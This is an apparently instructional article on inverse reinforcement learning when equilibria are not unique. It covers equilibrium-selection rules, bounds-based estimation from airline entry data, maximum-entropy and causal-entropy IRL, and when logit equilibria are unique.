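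An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much the inferred rewards depend on the prior. Two simulated players contest a ball on a grid of four rows and five columns, with 800 possible states, and may shoot at any time. The observer tries to infer each player's chance of scoring from each square, given both players' full policies. Lin and colleagues tried six priors, combining three guesses at the rewards with two covariance matrices. With the vaguest guess and all rewards treated as unrelated, the typical error in the scoring chances was 0.45. With the same guess and a covariance matrix based on the assumption that the chance of scoring depends only on where the shooter stands, the error fell to 0.07. The best prior gave an error of 0.03.

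A new player then used the learned rewards to plan against one of the original players, in 10,000 rounds with a changed rule for losing the ball. The player relying on the vaguest prior lost every game that had a winner, while a player moving at random won 23% of such games. A player relying on the better covariance, still with the vaguest guess, won 49.6%, about as many as a player who knew the true rewards. The policies were the same in every case, so the difference came from the prior alone.

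For games that are not zero-sum, Lin and colleagues conclude that the observer has to assume how the players select an equilibrium, and that this assumption will affect the rewards recovered. They suggest that players might pick uniformly among all the equilibria, or be more likely to pick those worth more to them.

Neither suggestion works in every game. A uniform choice runs into the continuum problem again at θ = 0, and a rule based on payoffs cannot distinguish keeping left from keeping right. A payoff rule can also pick an unexpected equilibrium. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for General-sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) uses the game of chicken as an example of multiple equilibria. Two drivers head towards each other, and each may swerve or go straight. Both receive 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver receives 2 and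 the other receives 7. In two of the equilibria, one driver always swerves and the other never does, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, for a total of about 9.33. One assumption the paper considers is that players choose the equilibrium with the largest total. Here that is the third equilibrium, the only one in which the drivers sometimes collide.

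### Estimating the selection rule

An observer who doesn't know the selection rule can treat it as another unknown and estimate it together with the reward. Cooper describes the version with two equilibria, one pessimistic and one optimistic. In each period the players follow the pessimistic one with probability w and the optimistic one with probability 1 − w, so the likelihood of one observation is

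L(θ, w) = w × P(observation | θ, pessimistic) + (1 − w) × P(observation | θ, optimistic)

and the likelihood of the whole record is the product of these terms. The observer then looks for the θ and w that maximise it.

In the driving game, six meetings on the left and four on the right fit this model well. If θ is positive and drivers keep left at 60% of meetings and right at the rest, the record has likelihood 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. If θ is negative, the likelihood is at most (1/4)¹⁰ under any selection rule, which is about 1,250 times smaller. The observer learns the sign of θ and how often drivers keep left, but still learns nothing about the size of θ.

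Estimating the equilibrium selection rule does not always separate it from the reward. Cooper works through an example from Jovanovic's *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (1989), presented here with different letters. Two people each decide whether to take part in a joint activity. Taking part costs c and brings a benefit b only if the other person also takes part. The cost varies from period to period, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the players see it but the researcher does not. Both staying out is always an equilibrium, because neither person gains by taking part alone. Both taking part is also an equilibrium whenever b is at least c. If b is between 0 and 1, this happens in a fraction b of periods.

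If the players always take part when they can, the participation rate equals b, so the researcher can read the benefit directly from the data. If they are so pessimistic that they never take part, the data contain no information about b. If they take part with probability w whenever both equilibria exist, the participation rate is w × b. A rate of 30% is consistent with a benefit of 0.3 and players who always coordinate, or with a benefit of 0.6 and players who coordinate half the time. The likelihood is well defined for every pair of values of b and w, but even with unlimited data the researcher could not tell these two cases apart. The researcher could still infer from such data that b is at least 0.3, since w cannot exceed 1.

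To do better, a researcher has to restrict how w may vary. Ciliberto and Tamer report that Bjorn and Vuong (1985) assumed a constant selection probability, and that Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2005, published 2010) later used a more flexible formula. Such a formula might make an equilibrium more probable if it has a higher total payoff or involves no randomising. This requires more computation, because the researcher must find every equilibrium at each candidate reward to calculate the weight of any one of them. The chosen formula may also be wrong. One based only on payoffs and randomising would give "both Left" and "both Right" equal weight in the driving game, however often drivers were recorded keeping left.

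### Predicting less

In their early 1990s studies of which firms enter which markets, Bresnahan and Reiss instead looked for a feature that all the equilibria share and built the likelihood for that feature alone.

Suppose two airlines are each considering a route, and either would earn 2 by flying it alone but lose 1 if both flew it. If neither randomises, there are two equilibria, one for each airline flying alone. A model that has to predict which airline flies is therefore incomplete. But exactly one airline flies in both equilibria, so a model can predict the number of airlines instead. That number is zero on routes where even one airline would lose money, and two on routes where both could profit. Each set of profits therefore gives one number, and ordinary maximum likelihood applies. Observing only whether two drivers crashed works the same way.

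This discards the identity of the entrants, which may be what the researcher wants to explain. It also requires several assumptions. Researchers have to exclude mixed equilibria, such as the one in which each airline flies with probability 2/3 and the probability that exactly one flies is only 4/9. They have to know in advance that rivals hurt each other. If each airline instead gained from the other's presence, there could be one equilibrium with both on the route and another with neither. And, as Ciliberto and Tamer explain, with more than two firms, the firms must have similar effects on their rivals. If one airline is large and two are small, the large airline may fly alone in one equilibrium and both small ones may fly in another, so the number of entrants is ambiguous too.

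### Bounds without a selection rule

Ciliberto and Tamer make no assumption about selection at all. They use only the fact that a selection probability lies between 0 and 1. For given parameters, an outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is an equilibrium of any kind:

P(only equilibrium) ≤ P(outcome) ≤ P(only equilibrium) + P(one of several equilibria)

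Suppose that, under one candidate for the parameters, American Airlines flying alone is the only equilibrium on 30% of routes and one of two equilibria on another 20%. American should then fly alone on 30% to 50% of routes. The researcher can reject this candidate if the true figure is 55%, but not if it is 40%. The estimate is the set of all candidates that the researcher cannot reject.

In the driving game, an observer can learn about θ without a likelihood or a selection rule. If θ is negative, (Left, Left) has a probability of at most 1/4 at each meeting, whichever equilibrium the drivers follow, so a long record of only (Left, Left) rules out every negative θ, though not zero. The premise-by-premise argument shows that equilibrium behaviour does not supply a single likelihood, but it leaves open how much the observer can infer without one.

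Ciliberto and Tamer studied 2,742 airline markets in the United States, each a pair of airports, using records from 2001. They modelled six potential entrants: American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized carriers and a group of small low-cost ones. Each could enter or stay out, so a market had 64 possible line-ups. For each set of parameters, they simulated the unobserved part of profits, checked every line-up to find the equilibria in which no airline randomises, and counted how often each line-up was the only equilibrium and how often it was one of several.

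When they forced all airlines to have the same effect on their rivals, as earlier studies had, the number of entrants was always unique, but 83.7% of markets had several equilibria that differed in who entered. When they let the effects differ, 52.3% of markets had equilibria that differed in the number of entrants. Assuming identical effects had also distorted other estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the influence of distance on an airline's profit was 4.4 to 7.0 on the model's scale with identical effects, but 0.1 to 1.0 with different effects. The intervals for the airlines' effects on each other were also informative. The presence of a small low-cost carrier lowered rivals' profits by 14.6 to 19.6, and the presence of American lowered them by 8.8 to 10.9.

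Bounds of this sort are less precise and take more computing time. The number of line-ups to check doubles with each additional firm, and the researcher must repeat the check for every simulated market and every candidate parameter value. The inequalities also apply to each line-up separately, without requiring the selection probabilities within a market to sum to 1, so they can retain parameter values that a fuller analysis would reject. A model with many equilibria is also hard to refute. Ciliberto and Tamer counted a market as correctly predicted if *any* of the model's equilibria matched the airlines actually present, and even by that generous standard the model with different effects was right in only 32.6% of markets.

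The bounds tighten when a variable changes one player's incentives but not the others'. Ciliberto and Tamer prove that in a game with two firms this can narrow the set to a single point, if the change can be large enough. An airline with prohibitive costs on a route will stay out whatever its rival does, so the rival faces a one-agent decision with no equilibrium to select. In their airline study, these variables were each carrier's own costs and, in the simpler version of the model, its presence at the two airports. On the road, a tram would serve the same purpose. Its rails keep it on the left, so a driver who meets one and moves left reveals a positive θ without any convention between them. Two-step estimators use a related idea by first estimating how the other players behave and then treating that behaviour as fixed.

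## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assign one behaviour to each reward?

A likelihood needs a model of behaviour that turns each reward into one probability distribution, and neither optimal policies nor Nash equilibria provide such a model. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, still uses a likelihood but models behaviour as the most random of all the ways of behaving that match the demonstrations' average features. For a single agent, there is exactly one such behaviour. With several agents, the players' policies are multiplied together, and the proof of uniqueness no longer holds.

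### Matching averages

The method builds on a result that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. Let f(τ) be the feature totals along a path τ, and let f̄ be their average over the demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, a path's return is θ·f(τ). Any behaviour whose average totals equal f̄ then has the same expected return as the demonstrator, whatever θ is, so an imitator can match that return without knowing the weights.

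Many behaviours can match the same recorded average. Suppose a driver can reach work by three routes, with zero, one and two toll gates, and that ten recorded trips pass six gates in all, or 0.6 per trip. The driver might take the route with no gates 40% of the time and the one-gate route 60%. Taking the route with no gates 70% of the time and the two-gate route 30% gives the same average, and so does any mixture of these two behaviours. Requiring optimality does not single out one behaviour, just as it did not for the commuter with two routes.

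Ziebart and colleagues choose among the matching behaviours by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with the evidence, because any other choice would favour some paths without evidence for doing so. The two habits above have entropies of 0.673 and 0.611. The matching behaviour with the highest entropy, 0.975, is to take the free route on 55.4% of trips, the one-gate route on 29.2% and the two-gate route on 15.4%.

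### From entropy to path probabilities

Those percentages come from a short calculation. Assume for now that the environment is deterministic, so that the agent's actions fix its path. The problem is to choose a probability P(τ) for every path so as to

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The standard technique is to turn each constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. With multipliers θ for the features and μ for the total probability, the quantity to maximise, the Lagrangian, becomes

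Λ = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + μ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of Λ with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

So log P(τ) equals θ·f(τ) plus a constant that is the same for every path. The constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1, which gives

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ))

The sum Z(θ) over all possible paths is called the partition function. The multipliers θ were introduced only to enforce the match, but they also serve as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72. In the toll example, each gate multiplies a path's probability by 0.527, so the weight on gates is ln 0.527, or −0.64.

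When the commuter has only two routes, matching the average fully determines the probability of each route. The commuter takes A on 70% of trips, so the weight on A is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, the same value that the Boltzmann policy gave.

### The dual problem is maximum likelihood

Substituting the exponential formula back into Λ leaves a function of θ alone, known as the dual function:

g(θ) = log Z(θ) − θ·f̄

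The correct multipliers minimise g. The average log-probability of a demonstration under the same formula is θ·f̄ − log Z(θ), which equals −g(θ), so the weights that solve the entropy problem are also the maximum-likelihood weights. Zeng and colleagues prove the same duality for their discounted, infinite-horizon version of maximum-likelihood IRL.

The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

f̄ − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ)

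or observed feature totals minus expected ones. If the observer of the toll roads starts from θ = 0, the model uses each route a third of the time and expects one gate per trip. The record has 0.6, so the gradient is −0.4 and the weight on gates falls. At −0.64 the model also expects 0.6 gates and the gradient is zero. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so this is its maximum.

The likelihood depends on the record only through f̄, so records with the same f̄ produce the same estimate. Four free trips and six one-gate trips give the same estimate as seven free trips and three two-gate trips, although the second driver never used the one-gate route. An observer who thinks this difference matters has to add a feature for it.

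### Why there is only one behaviour

Suppose two different distributions, P and Q, both matched f̄ and both had the highest possible entropy, H\*. Let M be the distribution that follows P or Q with equal probability. Its average feature totals are halfway between those of P and Q, which both equal f̄, so M also matches f̄. The function −x log x curves downwards everywhere (its second derivative is −1/x), which makes entropy strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. M would therefore have an entropy above H\*, which contradicts H\* being the highest.

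This gives one behaviour for each set of feature averages, whereas a likelihood requires one for each reward. The same argument covers that case. For a fixed θ, the exponential formula is the distribution that maximises

Σ P(τ) θ·f(τ) + H(P)

which is expected return plus entropy. The first term is linear in P, so the sum is still strictly concave, and a mixture of two different maximisers would beat them both. For Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, this uniqueness is a reason to prefer the method when the aim is to predict behaviour.

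In the driving game, a driver who meets a tram that always keeps left receives θ for Left and 0 for Right, and the model gives Left a probability of e^θ/(1 + e^θ). This is 0.73 at θ = 1, 0.5 at θ = 0 and 0.27 at θ = −1. If the driver chooses Left in all ten of ten meetings, the likelihoods are about 0.044, 0.00098 and 0.000002 respectively. Even at θ = 0, the model now predicts a definite behaviour, in which the driver chooses each side with equal probability.

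The reward weights need not be unique. If some combination of features has the same total on every path, shifting the weights by that combination's coefficients does not change the likelihood. Suppose the observer of the toll roads counts both gates and "gates avoided", defined as two minus the number of gates. Raising both weights by the same amount adds the same constant to the reward of every route, and dividing by Z(θ) cancels it. Weights of −0.64 and 0, 0 and 0.64, or −0.32 and 0.32 therefore all predict the same driving.

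Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function φ of the state, leaves the policy unchanged in every environment. The agent gains φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Doubling the reward to −1.28 per gate, however, would make the driver take the free route on 74% of trips instead of 55%. As with any softmax policy, the data determine the reward's scale only relative to λ, which these formulas set to 1.

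If no recorded trip passed a gate, no finite weight would fit the record best, just as when a commuter always takes route A. Ziebart and colleagues cite a remedy by Dudík and Schapire, who showed that requiring the averages to match only approximately amounts to penalising large weights.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The 2008 paper used data from real drivers to compare the method with other models, including the action-by-action Boltzmann model of Ramachandran and Amir. A map with three equally good routes from A to B shows how these two models differ. At the first junction, the driver takes either route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. The action model gives both first turns the same value, so each has a probability of 50%. The fork then divides its 50% equally, leaving routes 1 and 2 with 25% each. The maximum-entropy model compares whole paths and gives each route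 a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues object that the action model can make the best path less probable than a worse one just because the best path has more junctions.

Counting whole paths also makes the prediction depend on how the map is drawn. If route 3 were redrawn as two almost identical lanes, the maximum-entropy model would raise the route's combined share from a third to a half, even though the driver has gained no meaningfully new option.

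The experiment used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering twelve weeks, more than 3,000 hours and over 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues represented the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic decision process with more than 300,000 road segments as states. They used 22 features to describe each segment's road type, speed and lanes, and the turns a driver makes. They divided the GPS traces into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. They gave each model the start and destination of a trip, and the model had to predict the route.

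| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance | Average log-probability of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected speed | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action model, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

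The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, by statistically significant margins. Its lead over the action model was only about one percentage point in shared distance but larger in log-probability, where a difference of 1.06 means that it gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the action model did. Ziebart and colleagues also used the model to predict the destinations of half-finished trips, by combining route probabilities with a prior over destinations. These results measure only prediction. The experiment could not show whether the learned weights were right, because the drivers' real preferences were unknown.

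### When outcomes are random

On a road map, a turn leads where the driver expects. In most decision problems it may not, and the exponential formula then needs correcting. The 2008 paper multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its transitions:

P(τ | θ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / Z(θ)

Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour, and it goes wrong when chance matters more. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability, so that both options are worth 1 on average. The safe path has weight e¹ = 2.72, winning has weight ½e² = 3.69, and losing has weight ½e⁰ = 0.5. The gamble has 4.19 of the total weight of 6.91, so the model predicts that the agent gambles with probability 0.61.

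The error comes from averaging exp(reward) over outcomes instead of averaging the reward. That average is 4.19, and the model treats the gamble as if it were worth the logarithm, 1.43. The path distribution also gives the gamble an 88% chance of winning, although the coin is fair. It is as if the agent could choose the winning outcome by accepting a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, which would reduce the payoff from 2 to 1.31.

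This distorts the inferred reward as well. Suppose an unknown weight θ multiplies all the payoffs, and the agent gambles exactly half the time. Under the 2008 formula, the probability of gambling is above one half for every θ except zero, so an observer who fits the formula to the agent's choices concludes that the agent does not care about payoffs. In fact, these choices carry no information about θ, because the two options have the same average payoff at any weight.

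The error is worse when the stakes are larger. Gleave and Toyer simplify an example from Ziebart's (2010) thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, in which a safe path leads to a reward of 1 in two steps. A shortcut takes one step but half the time leads to a reward of −100 instead, so it is worth −49.5 on average. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, the 2008 formula still predicts that it prefers the shortcut, because the weight of the disaster, ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, is practically zero and cannot offset the weight of a quick success.

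Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved the problem by changing which entropy the method maximises. The entropy of a whole path has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's chance events. An agent that maximised the total would take the gamble above two-thirds of the time, in order to collect the coin's uncertainty along with its own. Causal entropy counts only the first part, the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knew when it chose:

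H(actions ‖ states) = Σₜ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Maximising this subject to the same matching constraints, with the transition probabilities given, leads to the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first equation takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes, and only the second, which covers the agent's own choice, uses exponentials. Gambling and not gambling therefore both have Q = 1, so the agent gambles with probability 0.5. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second equation with a maximum would give the usual equations for an optimal policy.

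V(s) includes future entropy as well as future reward. On the map with three equally good routes, the road towards the fork has a value log 2 higher than route 3 because it leads to a choice between two equal roads. The driver is therefore twice as likely to take that road as route 3, and each route again has probability 1/3. In any deterministic environment without discounting, the intermediate values cancel when π is multiplied along a path, so the path's probability is exp(total reward − V(s₁)). This is the 2008 formula, with Z equal to exp V(s₁).

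To fit the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess and solves the soft Bellman equations backwards from the last step. It then runs the resulting policy forwards to find how often the agent visits each state, compares the expected features with the observed ones, adjusts the weights, and repeats. The computation grows linearly with the number of steps, even though the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

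With a finite number of steps, the backward pass determines each value in turn, so each reward has only one policy. With an infinite horizon and discounting, log-sum-exp still guarantees a single solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the initial error. At γ = 0.98, up to 13% of the initial error may remain after 100 rounds.

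The mixing proof requires more care here than it did for paths. If an agent chooses A twice under one policy and B twice under another, averaging the policies decision by decision makes "A twice" happen a quarter of the time instead of half. Gleave and Toyer therefore warn that the problem is not convex in the policy. The 2010 paper avoids this by using the probability of a whole sequence of actions, with each action conditioned on the states seen so far. Expected features are linear in those probabilities and causal entropy is concave in them, so the earlier proof applies.

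In one of the paper's experiments, three simulated agents chased and fled from each other on a four-by-four grid where moves failed at random. The causal model consistently predicted their actions better than a model that treated chance the way the 2008 model did. In another experiment, the causal model learned to hover a simulated helicopter from five clumsy flights. Maximum margin planning did badly on the same flights because no cost function made them optimal.

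Later work still uses the 2008 formula. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects earlier work that gave it as the causal solution for random environments, where soft action values must replace the rewards. Yu et al. and Chen et al. also use it for their single-agent likelihoods.

### Estimating the partition function

Everything so far assumes that the observer can compute Z(θ), which is a sum over all possible paths. A driver with three choices at each of twenty junctions has about 3.5 billion paths. The backward pass computes the sum without listing every path, but it requires states that are few enough to list and transition probabilities that are known. A robot with continuous joint angles satisfies neither condition.

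Sampling offers a way round. Draw paths from some distribution q that is easy to sample, and give each one the weight

w(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / q(τ)

The average weight estimates Z, and the weighted average of the features estimates the expected totals in the gradient. In the toll example at θ = −0.64, sampling the three routes equally often gives weights of 3, 1.58 and 0.83, whose average is 1.81, the true value of Z. If q rarely took the free route, the few samples that did would have very large weights and dominate the estimate. The ideal q is the model's own distribution, because every weight then equals Z and a single sample is enough to estimate Z. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, moves q towards this distribution with a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward.

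Adversarial IRL, by Fu, Luo and Levine, replaces the weights with a contest between two learners. One is a policy π that generates behaviour. The other is a discriminator, which sees a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is a learned function, usually a neural network. Training the discriminator adjusts f to distinguish the two sources, while the policy is trained to make them harder to distinguish by maximising log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives f(s, a) − log π(a | s), a reward of f plus an entropy bonus. Training the policy therefore solves the maximum-entropy problem for the current f without computing Z.

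At the contest's optimum, the policy matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere, and f equals log π. For the toll roads, f would be −0.59, −1.23 and −1.87, and the steps of 0.64 recover the cost of a gate. When actions have later consequences, f is the soft advantage Q − V, which mixes the immediate reward with later rewards. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g(s, a) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s). Under suitable assumptions, g recovers the true reward up to a constant. Gleave and Toyer stress that the main theorems require deterministic transitions.

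Gleave and Toyer also warn that good scores can be misleading. In many benchmark tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and a common implementation error sets the reward to zero after that point. If the reward network can only output positive values, the robot then learns to stay upright regardless of what the network learned from the demonstrations. In one simulated hopping task, a constant reward is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. They recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

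When a neural network represents the reward, the reward is no longer linear in its parameters, so the feature-matching argument no longer applies. Each reward still has one soft-optimal policy and so one likelihood, but the likelihood may have several peaks.

### Is entropy an assumption about people?

A driver need not be as random as the evidence allows. The two drivers with six gates in ten trips had definite habits, and the maximum-entropy model is wrong about both. A critic can fairly say that the method gets its single behaviour from an untested assumption about people.

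Ziebart and colleagues reply, in the 2010 paper, with a theorem about log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The theorem states that, among all forecasts, the maximum-causal-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case loss over all behaviours with the given feature averages. The toll example shows why. The model's log-probability for a route is −0.64 times its number of gates, minus log Z. Its average therefore depends only on the average number of gates, so the model's expected loss is 0.975 for *any* driver who passes 0.6 gates per trip, including the two with definite habits. Any other forecast has a loss above 0.975 if the driver behaves as the maximum-entropy model predicts. A forecast based on the second driver's habits, which gives the one-gate route zero probability, would have an infinite loss on the first driver.

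The observer can therefore use maximum entropy as a cautious forecast about a person whose habits are unknown, without believing that people are random. However, the forecast is cautious only relative to the loss used to score it. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, generalise the principle to other losses, each with its own version of entropy, and the exponential form is specific to log-loss.

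Economists derive the same probabilities from a different assumption about people. In the dynamic discrete choice models that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes, the agent is fully rational, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. If the shocks follow the bell-like type 1 extreme value distribution, the model yields the same softmax policy and soft Bellman equations. An observer therefore cannot tell from the actions alone whether the agent was erratic or was responding rationally to private shocks.

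The worst-case theorem is a good reason to use the method for forecasting, but it doesn't establish that θ is what the person wants. Its guarantee also covers only the situation in which the observer measured the averages. If the two-gate road closes, the model predicts that the driver will take the free route on 65% of trips and the one-gate route on 35%. But no one has measured how many gates this driver passes on the new network, so the theorem no longer limits the loss. The new prediction depends on the assumption that the driver actually weighs each gate at −0.64 and chooses as randomly as before.

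## Does adding entropy leave a game with only one equilibrium?

Adding entropy to a single agent's return leaves one best policy for each reward. In a game where every player's return includes entropy, each player has exactly one best response once the other players' policies are fixed, because it then faces a single-agent problem. But the game may still have more than one equilibrium, since an equilibrium is any joint policy in which all the players are best-responding at once. For example, if driver 2 nearly always keeps left, driver 1's only best response may be to nearly always keep left too, and the same is true for keeping right.

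Whether a single equilibrium remains depends on the game and on how large the entropy bonus is compared with the rewards.

### Logit equilibrium

The standard model of noisy players comes from Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, who introduced the quantal response equilibrium for one-shot games in 1995 and extended it in 1998 to games where players move in sequence. In its usual form, the logit equilibrium, every player i chooses action a with probability

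πᵢ(a) = exp(λr̄ᵢ(a)) / Σ_b exp(λr̄ᵢ(b))

where r̄ᵢ(a) is the reward that player i expects from a, given the other players' policies. This is a Boltzmann policy, except that the expected rewards depend on other policies of the same form.

*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) equivalently defines a logit equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player also receives a bonus for the entropy of its own policy, with weight 1/λ. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula by assuming that players misjudge the cost of each action by a random amount and then pick the action that seems to have the lowest cost.

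Every finite game has at least one logit equilibrium, as Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*. The players' logit responses to a joint policy form another joint policy, which changes continuously with the first. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that at least one joint policy is its own logit response, and so an equilibrium, but it does not limit how many there are.

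### How much noise the driving game needs

In the driving game at λ = 1, the two drivers keep left with probabilities

p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(2q − 1))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(2p − 1)))

Tossing fair coins, p = q = ½, solves both equations for every θ. When θ is positive, any other solution must also have p = q. Both equations apply the same increasing function, so p > q would imply q > p, which is impossible.

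The equilibria are therefore the points where driver 1's response, plotted against q, crosses the diagonal. The curve is steepest at q = ½, where its slope is θ/2. If θ ≤ 2, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and crosses it only once. If θ > 2, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at q = ½, so it must cross again on each side. For other values of λ, the condition for a single equilibrium is λθ ≤ 2.

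The table gives the equilibria at λ = 1 and the likelihood of ten (Left, Left) meetings under each.

| θ | Probability of Left for each driver | Likelihood of ten (Left, Left) meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.5 | 0.855, 0.5 or 0.145 | 0.044, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3 | 0.929, 0.5 or 0.071 | 0.23, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻²³ |
| 4 | 0.979, 0.5 or 0.021 | 0.65, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻³⁴ |

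At θ = 3 the likelihood still has three values, as it did without entropy, so the observer still needs a rule for selecting an equilibrium. However, none of the values is zero any more, so one driver's mistake no longer rules out a reward.

Below the threshold, noise gradually removes any convention. Suppose θ = 1 and driver 2 keeps left 90% of the time. Driver 1 responds by keeping left 69% of the time, driver 2 responds to that with 59%, driver 1 with 55%, and so on towards 50%. At θ = 3, a slight bias can grow into a convention. If driver 2 keeps left 51% of the time, the next two responses are 51.5% and 52.2%, and later ones keep rising towards 92.9%.

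The uniqueness proof for a single agent relied on entropy being strictly concave, and it is still concave here. What goes wrong is the reward term. The driving game is a potential game, meaning that a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own reward whenever that player alone changes policy. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) shows that the potential plus the players' weighted entropies does the same job for the game with entropy. For two drivers at λ = 1 this function is

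θ(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) + H(p) + H(q)

The function's entropy terms are concave, but the product pq is not. At θ = 1 entropy dominates, and the function has one peak, where both drivers toss coins. At θ = 3 it has two peaks of height 3.12, one for each convention, and the coin tosses are a saddle point between them at 2.89. Averaging each driver's probabilities across the two conventions gives this saddle point, which is lower than either peak. For a single agent, the function would be higher at the average of two maximisers than at either one.

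### One calculation for all two-player games

The same threshold follows from an argument that covers every two-player one-shot game. Write A for the table of player 1's rewards and B for player 2's, with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2. Suppose (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both logit equilibria, where each letter now stands for a full list of action probabilities. Taking logarithms of the logit formula gives log p(a) = λ(Aq)(a) minus a constant. Subtract the same equation for p′, multiply by p(a) − p′(a), and add up over the actions:

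Σₐ (p(a) − p′(a))(log p(a) − log p′(a)) = λ(p − p′)ᵀA(q − q′)

The constants vanish because both lists of probabilities sum to 1. Call the left-hand side D(p, p′). It is never negative, because a larger probability has a larger logarithm, and it is zero only if p and p′ are the same. Player 2 has a matching equation with B, and the sum of the two is

D(p, p′) + D(q, q′) = λ(p − p′)ᵀ(A + B)(q − q′)

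If the game is zero-sum, A + B is zero, so the right-hand side is zero too. Both terms on the left must then be zero, so the two equilibria are identical. A regularised zero-sum game therefore has only one equilibrium at every λ, however small the entropy bonus.

For other games, let S be the gap between the highest and lowest total reward that the two players can receive together. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound in information theory, makes the left-hand side at least d₁² + d₂², where d₁ and d₂ add up the absolute changes in each player's probabilities. The right-hand side is at most λSd₁d₂/2, which in turn is at most λS(d₁² + d₂²)/4. Two different equilibria are therefore impossible if

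λS < 4

This makes precise the idea that enough noise leaves only one equilibrium. In the driving game, S is 2|θ|, so the condition becomes λ|θ| < 2. Extra equilibria appear in that game as soon as λ|θ| exceeds 2, so no weaker condition on S would guarantee a single equilibrium in every game. In other games, the condition can be much stricter than necessary.

### Zero-sum games

Matching pennies is the driving game with one change: driver 2 now wants to avoid driver 1, and pays θ whenever they match. Driver 1's formula stays the same and the sign in driver 2's reverses:

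q = 1/(1 + exp(λθ(2p − 1)))

With θ positive, driver 1 goes left more often when driver 2 does, but driver 2 goes left less often when driver 1 does. Composing the two responses therefore gives a decreasing function of p, which can equal p at only one point. The game therefore has only one equilibrium, p = q = ½, whatever λ is.

However, a unique equilibrium does not guarantee an informative likelihood. In this game, each driver goes left with probability 0.5 at every θ, so each record is equally likely under all rewards. To learn θ, the observer needs a game where behaviour changes with it. Suppose driver 2 loses 2θ from a match on the left but only θ from a match on the right. At λ = 1, drivers 1 and 2 then go left with probabilities 0.522 and 0.362 respectively when θ = 1, and 0.427 and 0.301 when θ = 3. With a long record, the observer could distinguish these two values of θ.

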